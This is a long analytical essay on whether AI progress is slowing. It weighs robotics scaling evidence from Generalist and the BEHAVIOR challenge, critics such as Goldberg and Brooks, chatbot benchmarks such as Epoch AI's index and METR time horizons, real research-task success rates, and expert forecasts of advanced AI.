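The boldest claims about scaling come from Generalist, a start-up. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, a dataset growing by over 10,000 hours a week. The company found that the error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law of the amount of training data. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 7 billion kept improving.

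Generalist pre-trained GEN-0's successor, GEN-1, released in April 2026, on over 500,000 hours of data. The company says all of this data came from people wearing cheap recording devices as they worked, not from robots, and each new task then needed about one hour of robot data. Average success was 19% without pre-training, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. These averages match the results for the three tasks for which the company gives separate figures: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company admits that other tasks it tried fell short of 99%. GEN-1 also had better algorithms and learned from its own trials, so the rise from 64% to 99% doesn't measure the effect of data alone.

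In August 2026 Generalist reported that a newer model could copy a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. According to *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model succeeded 59% of the time on ten short, simple tasks, and 83% of the time after brief training on five minutes of data per task.

The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. For GEN-0 it compared models blind, which reduces bias but does not replace an outside test. If the results hold up, robotics is at an early stage where more data still brings large gains.

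### What the 89% and the 12% measure

Independent results are available from a simulated competition, but a widely quoted comparison misdescribes them. The highlights of Stanford HAI's AI Index report that robots succeed in 89.4% of tasks in simulation but only 12% of "real household tasks", though the index's chapter on the tests shows that both figures come from simulations. Lynch repeats the 12% figure, with folding clothes and washing dishes as examples.

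The best result on 18 RLBench tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, is 89.4%, with 100 demonstrations of each task. The winning result in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which a simulated robot moves around a home and does longer jobs, is 12%. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced the first version of that benchmark, which was also simulated and had 100 household activities. Comparing the two results shows a gap between short and long tasks, but neither is a success rate in real homes.

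The length of the tasks could explain the whole gap. If a robot completes each short step 89.4% of the time, its chance of completing 19 steps in a row is

0.894¹⁹ ≈ 12%

The two tests involve different robots and models, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that modest gains on single steps could bring large gains on whole jobs, as happened with chatbots.

The 2025 winner completed 12.4% of the jobs and achieved about 26% of the individual goals. An outside team that built on Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came second, with 11.4%. The team's paper, *Openpi Comet* (2025), reports that more pre-training and more training on the tasks both helped.

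The 2026 challenge doubled the number of activities to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times a human demonstrator's average, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). The runner-up still completed 41.2% of the jobs on the official private test. The team warns in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) that differences between the two years' rules limit the comparison. Still, a rise from about 12% to 41% under a tighter time limit is probably real progress.

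Progress is also uneven. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that in another team's own tests, the robot cooked a brisket in seven of ten attempts but never managed to clean a patio. The runner-up would have reached 79.5% if its best past result for each situation had counted. A chatbot can make many attempts and discard the failures, but a robot's failures can cause damage it can't undo, such as a broken glass.

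Some of the newest methods borrow directly from chatbots. *RoboHarness* (2026) describes a general-purpose Qwen model that controls a simulated robot by following a human-written procedure, and claims better results than specialised robot models. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents practise a task in simulation and revise the robot's code after each failure. These methods should improve as chatbots do, so a plateau in chatbots would also slow progress in robotics.

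### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots have far too little data to improve the way chatbots did. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and pictures used to train a leading model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of experience and took almost a year to collect. At that pace, a dataset as large as a chatbot's would take about 100,000 years to collect.

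Llama-3's 15 trillion training tokens give a similar figure. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so someone who reads 240 words a minute without ever sleeping would need

15 × 10¹² × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 89,000 years

The size of the gap is therefore plausible, but the waiting time assumes that data collection never speeds up. Generalist's 500,000 hours come to 57 years. If that amount doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 years of experience in about 11 years. Goldberg could object that most of Generalist's hours aren't robot data, since he counts only video combined with a robot's motion commands.

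An hour of robot experience also contains more tokens than an hour of reading. A reader gets through about 19,000 tokens in an hour, while an hour of video, at the previous section's one picture per second, is over 900,000. Measured in tokens, the gap shrinks to about 2,000 years, though much of the video is repetitive. Robots may need less data than chatbots anyway, because they can start from models that already recognise cups and understand instructions.

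Money could close much of the gap. Paying people $20 an hour to steer robots for 100,000 years, or about 877 million hours, would cost about $17.5 billion, plus the cost of the robots. The wages would be less than 3% of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Lin and colleagues found that repetition in the same place adds little, so the greater difficulty would be finding enough different homes, objects and tasks.

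Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video can replace this work. Simulation has worked well for robots that fly or walk, but when a gripper holds a glass, an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether the glass falls. Online video shows many people cooking and folding clothes, but computers can't reliably recover their precise finger movements in three dimensions. Generalist reports that its newest model could copy some tasks from a demonstration recorded in simulation, which partly answers Goldberg's doubt about simulation.

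Goldberg expects data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, and he asks how long that will take. In the meantime, he recommends combining learned models with traditional engineering to build robots that earn money and collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, does this.

### Touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, who led robotics research at MIT and has founded several robot companies, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that human hands are full of sensors and that people constantly use touch and force to adjust their grip. Companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to train humanoid robots mainly on video, which doesn't record touch or force.

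He rejects the usual comparison with speech recognition, which improved greatly once developers let networks learn from recordings. Before the networks received the sound, engineers cut it into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using decades of telephone research into what people need to hear to understand speech. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to record and process touch.

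Hands are another obstacle. Most robots still use two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that humanoids will do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids, and the companies that make humanoids have one to promote them.

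One reply is that many paid jobs need little dexterity. Generalist's robots fold boxes and pack phones, and the company reports some success with zips and jar lids. People who record demonstrations with hand-held grippers also feel the objects they handle, so their movements reflect touch even if the model receives no touch data. These abilities still fall far short of the tests Brooks cites from his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Brooks's argument gives strong reason to doubt that a machine could do every manual job, but less reason to doubt steady progress on simpler ones.

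### Learning on the job

Working robots could supply much of the missing data, and some already do. Goldberg says that Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. By late 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 driverless taxis making some 450,000 trips a week. But sorting packages teaches a robot little about working in a kitchen, and driving a taxi teaches it little about handling objects, since a taxi mainly has to avoid touching them.

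Collecting 100,000 years of experience in one year would take about 440,000 robots working 2,000 hours each. According to Stanford HAI, one of Figure's humanoids spent 11 months at a BMW factory and logged just over 1,250 hours, or 52 days of data from one workplace. To match the variety of chatbots' training data, robots would also have to work in many thousands of different places.

Reliability determines whether customers will pay for the robots in the meantime. Suppose a robot attempts 300 boxes an hour and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. At 99% success there are three failures an hour, so one person can look after ten robots. At 83% there are 51 failures, which would take 102 minutes to fix, so each robot would need more than one person. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make an experimental robot commercially viable. Homes are harder because nobody may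 be there to help, and remote operators would have to see inside the home.

Safety limits data collection in homes too. Scientific American reports that Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot because it might fall, and few kitchens have that much space. Stanford HAI also describes a test of 23 tasks with hazards such as fire and electricity, in which the best model, GPT-4o, had a safe success rate of only 64%. GPT-4o is now old, so newer models may do better.

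Repairs and human supervision are likely to cost more than the robots themselves, at least until robot hands last longer and failures become rare. The Norwegian company 1X offers a household robot for $20,000, or about $18 a day if it lasts three years, and some Chinese humanoids cost less than $5,000.

### Whether robots' experience helps chatbots

Generalist also makes the second claim, that robots' experience will improve AI in general. It argues that chatbots lack the intuition that comes from acting in the physical world, and that only such experience can make written knowledge "finally make sense". The company offers no test of this. GEN-1's success at folding boxes doesn't show whether the model reasons better about anything else.

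A proper test of whether robot data improves chatbots would compare models trained with and without it on tasks that involve no robot. Similar tests of pictures and video found little benefit beyond spatial reasoning. Google researchers came closer to such a test in 2023 with PaLM-E, a language model they trained further on pictures and robot data. The smallest version lost 87% of its performance at generating language and the largest lost about 4%, so size limited the harm, but neither version improved. The researchers did find a benefit in the other direction, since training on general pictures and text made the robots better.

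Robot data is also too scarce to relieve a shortage of text. At one picture per second, Generalist's 500,000 hours of robot data amount to about 460 billion tokens, or 3% of the tokens Meta used to train Llama-3. Models might still learn about cause and effect from robot experience in a way they can't from text, as LeCun expects of world models, but there is little evidence for this yet.

### Whether robots would arrive in time

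Those who expect robots to become a major source of progress mostly expect it soon. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called capable humanoids "a few-years-away problem". Later that year, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence told Dwarkesh Patel that his median estimate for when robots could run a household by themselves was 2030. According to Scientific American, Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Huang sells the chips and Levine builds the models, so their dates warrant some skepticism. Brooks's prediction covers only humanoids, and simpler machines such as Ambi's already earn money.

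If shortages of text and slower growth in spending began to hold chatbots back around 2028, robots could keep improving for some years because so much of their training data has yet to be collected. The gains in simulated housework and the results on real robots both make this likely. But people who use chatbots for law, medicine or programming would notice little of this progress, because it would be in a different field.

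Robots are also unlikely to replace the income that AI companies would lose if chatbots disappointed investors. At 1X's rental price of $499 a month, a million robots would bring in about $6 billion a year. The four largest technology companies need about $91 billion a year just to cover depreciation on their planned 2026 purchases, and earning that much would take about 15 million rented robots. AgiBot, one of China's main robot manufacturers, has built about 10,000 robots.

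## What measurements and forecasts show

Researchers have been testing chatbots for years, so the record is longer than it is for robots. If a plateau had begun, the best scores would have barely moved for about two years on tests where models could still improve. Flat scores on one test would not be enough evidence, because models may have reached the maximum score, or the test may contain errors or measure the wrong thing.

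### An index with no ceiling

To combine dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Suppose a is 0.2 and the benchmark has a difficulty of 150. A model with an ability of 140 should then score 12%, one at 150 should score 50% and one at 170 should score 98%. This benchmark can hardly distinguish a model at 170 from one at 180, but a harder benchmark can. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, which lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests.

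The size of a point on the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

In Epoch AI's tables, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is 17 points in about 13 months, or nearly 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

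A plateau would be easy to see on this scale. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Two years of progress at the recent pace would add 28 points, ten times the width of that interval. The closest thing to a plateau came early, when GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. No later model has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On a separate index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points in September, 6 more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

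It is harder to tell whether progress has sped up. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the results ranged from almost no acceleration (1.1-fold) to 2.9-fold, and none showed a slowdown.

Infobae reports that Anthropic's earlier figure, which left out its newest models, was 1.7, compared with METR's main estimate of 1.9. Naam argues that much of the publicly visible gain came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. Anthropic's redactions include METR's evidence that training compute was not the cause.

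### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures ability by the length of tasks. People first do each task, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon refers to human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

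METR first published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through both points has a b of about 0.58 and implies a success rate of about 97% on tasks that take a person one minute and 28% on tasks that take a person 24 hours.

Because this curve is so shallow, small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the horizon. If the measured rate is 60% when the true rate is 50%, the estimated horizon doubles. Errors of this size are normal when there are few long tasks. METR's set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and with 19 independent tasks a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original horizons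 took people eight hours or less.

In February 2026, METR had trouble measuring the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimate was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could show its limit. METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

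The overall trend is more reliable than any single measurement. Since 2019, the 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using more tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the 89-day pace.

On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. METR had to estimate how long people would need for many of the longest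 tasks, which adds uncertainty to the new task-length figures.

The models did worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show a weakness, but METR has no scores from two years ago to compare them with, so they don't establish a plateau.

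### How quickly hard tests fill up

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, test whether a model can handle unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the model has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. In ARC-AGI-3, it has to learn a game without instructions.

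| Test | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The later scores are from GPT-6 Astra, except the ARC-AGI-2 score, which Google reported for Gemini 3 Deep Think. GPT-6 Astra later solved the one remaining FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

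On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This is higher than the 62.7% because ARC Prize used a different harness, the program that passes the game to the model and manages its notes. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike, so it is the figure to compare with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July. The 99.9% comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The extra 37 points therefore reflect better software around the model, not progress over time. They support Marcus's view that such software matters a great deal, but both scores are far above any from the spring.

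Faulty tests complicate these records. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the test. But if the same share of Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and all of those impossible to solve, a perfect model could still have scored 58% on the old version, so most of the rise must be real.

SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, shows how errors can create a false plateau. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that had never seen the answers could therefore hardly score above

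(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%

and scores would level off there however much models improved. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which has the opposite effect.

Testing models on unsolved problems partly avoids the risk of leaked answers, since nobody has the answers yet. According to Williams, mathematicians have independently verified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Anthropic announced in November. A mathematician at the company found it while working with Claude, so it isn't evidence of what Claude could have done alone.

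### Success on real research tasks

Tests with clear instructions and checkable answers may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Some of the best evidence on ordinary work comes from OpenAI, which tracks how often its agents complete tasks for its own researchers. Naam read the first figures, from September, as flat. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* presented a longer series, based on a revised method, that no longer supports that reading for tasks that take a person two to eight hours. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

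Naam still has a point about reliability. Even after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, he estimates that OpenAI's agents have an 80% success rate on tasks of only about 16 minutes. For Google's agents, the task length is about nine minutes.

Both findings can be true. If typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups last 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), METR's formula gives the following horizons:

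| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

This rough calculation uses two success rates a month, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of tasks used. But it suggests that agents have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks and only slightly more dependable on short ones. Someone who has to check every answer gains less from occasional success on long tasks than from dependability on short ones.

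Naam also compares these figures with benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on Epoch AI's index. Extending that pattern to the newest models gives horizons 33 times as long as those he finds at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are often new to the material, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, which probably reflects how messy real work is.

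Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index. A high score on the index therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace a research employee. Without older models' results on the same tasks, we can't tell how fast the gap between models and employees is closing.

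### Weak ability or slow adoption

Weak results in the wider economy could also occur because people are slow to use what AI can already do. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At those figures, the number of releases per unit of coding activity fell by more than half, to about 46% of its earlier level (1.3 / 2.8).

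Some of the extra code may be poor or unnecessary, which would be a weakness of the AI. But people also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it before a release, and these steps can delay even excellent code. Downloads depend on how much software people want, and more apps do not give people more time to use them, so flat downloads are weak evidence about the AI's ability.

The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year, the best models gained about nine points in eight months. A firm counts as a user whether it relies on AI for one task or a hundred, so the share of firms mainly shows slow adoption and would barely change if models improved.

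Slow adoption can't explain the results at OpenAI, whose researchers use agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher's usage reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62% from September. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. The agents evidently help a great deal, so their failures on more than half of the longer tasks are probably due to limits in their ability and in the instructions they receive. The failures on METR's judgement tasks and Epoch AI's office work are also due to limited ability.

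### How steady gains can cost more and more

As in the first section's imaginary model, steady gains on the index are compatible with sharply falling returns per dollar. By the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used, models gain about 6.5 index points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of e. A gain of 15 points therefore requires

e^(15/6.5) ≈ 10

times the effective compute. If better algorithms supply a factor of 3 and better chips a factor of 1.4, spending has to grow about 2.4-fold to supply the rest. Suppose the first 15 points cost $1 billion. The next 15 then cost $2.4 billion and the 15 after that about $5.7 billion. The cost per point rises from $67 million to about $380 million, while the index climbs by 15 points every year.

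If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms improved as before, the index would still rise by about nine points a year instead of 15.

METR has also measured diminishing returns directly, using the model-training contest described earlier. It calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people are the better value. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons for six models, ranging from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The newer agents are better, but they still run out of useful ideas quickly as the budget grows.

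### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI depend heavily on the event they describe. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, mainly forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, the group reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its expectations had hardly changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

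Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

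These methods are less independent than their agreement suggests. Most extend a trend from about a year of data, and several rely on estimates by Anthropic's staff or on METR's interpretation of evidence that outsiders can't see. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were only 1.3-fold, which would remove much of the reason for the new dates. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that the people most alarmed belong to a small community and that other experts dispute many of their premises.

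The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, their median date is 2050. Together these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

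One long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus concerns a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, a language-reasoning test and a mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. Another long-running question concerns a milestone that requires passing a much harder Turing test with images and sound, and also a robot that can assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics could delay this second milestone even if chatbots improved quickly.

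| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
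| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Forecasters who choose a late date aren't necessarily predicting a plateau. If the index kept rising by 14 points a year until 2050, it would gain more than 300 points, so forecasters who choose 2050 must either expect progress to slow or think the remaining obstacles are things the index doesn't measure, such as judgement and reliability.

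### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of benchmark results have often been too cautious. Williams reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. This miss alone proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, and Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

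In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put the first general AI about 50 years away. By the time of Benjamin Todd's 2025 review, it had moved to around 2031. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters reacted too slowly to new evidence. Since the review, the median has moved slightly later.

People who expected fast progress have predicted benchmark results more accurately. Williams writes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. But one successful scenario is easier to remember than many failed ones, so this is modest evidence for his next forecast. Even people who follow the field closely have recently been too cautious. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

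Forecasts of real-world ability have sometimes been too high. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* based its figures on METR's tasks and warned that AI performance on real work might lag well behind. The next forecast depends much more directly on real work, because a company can't dismiss its researchers until AI systems can choose good questions and notice when an idea has failed.
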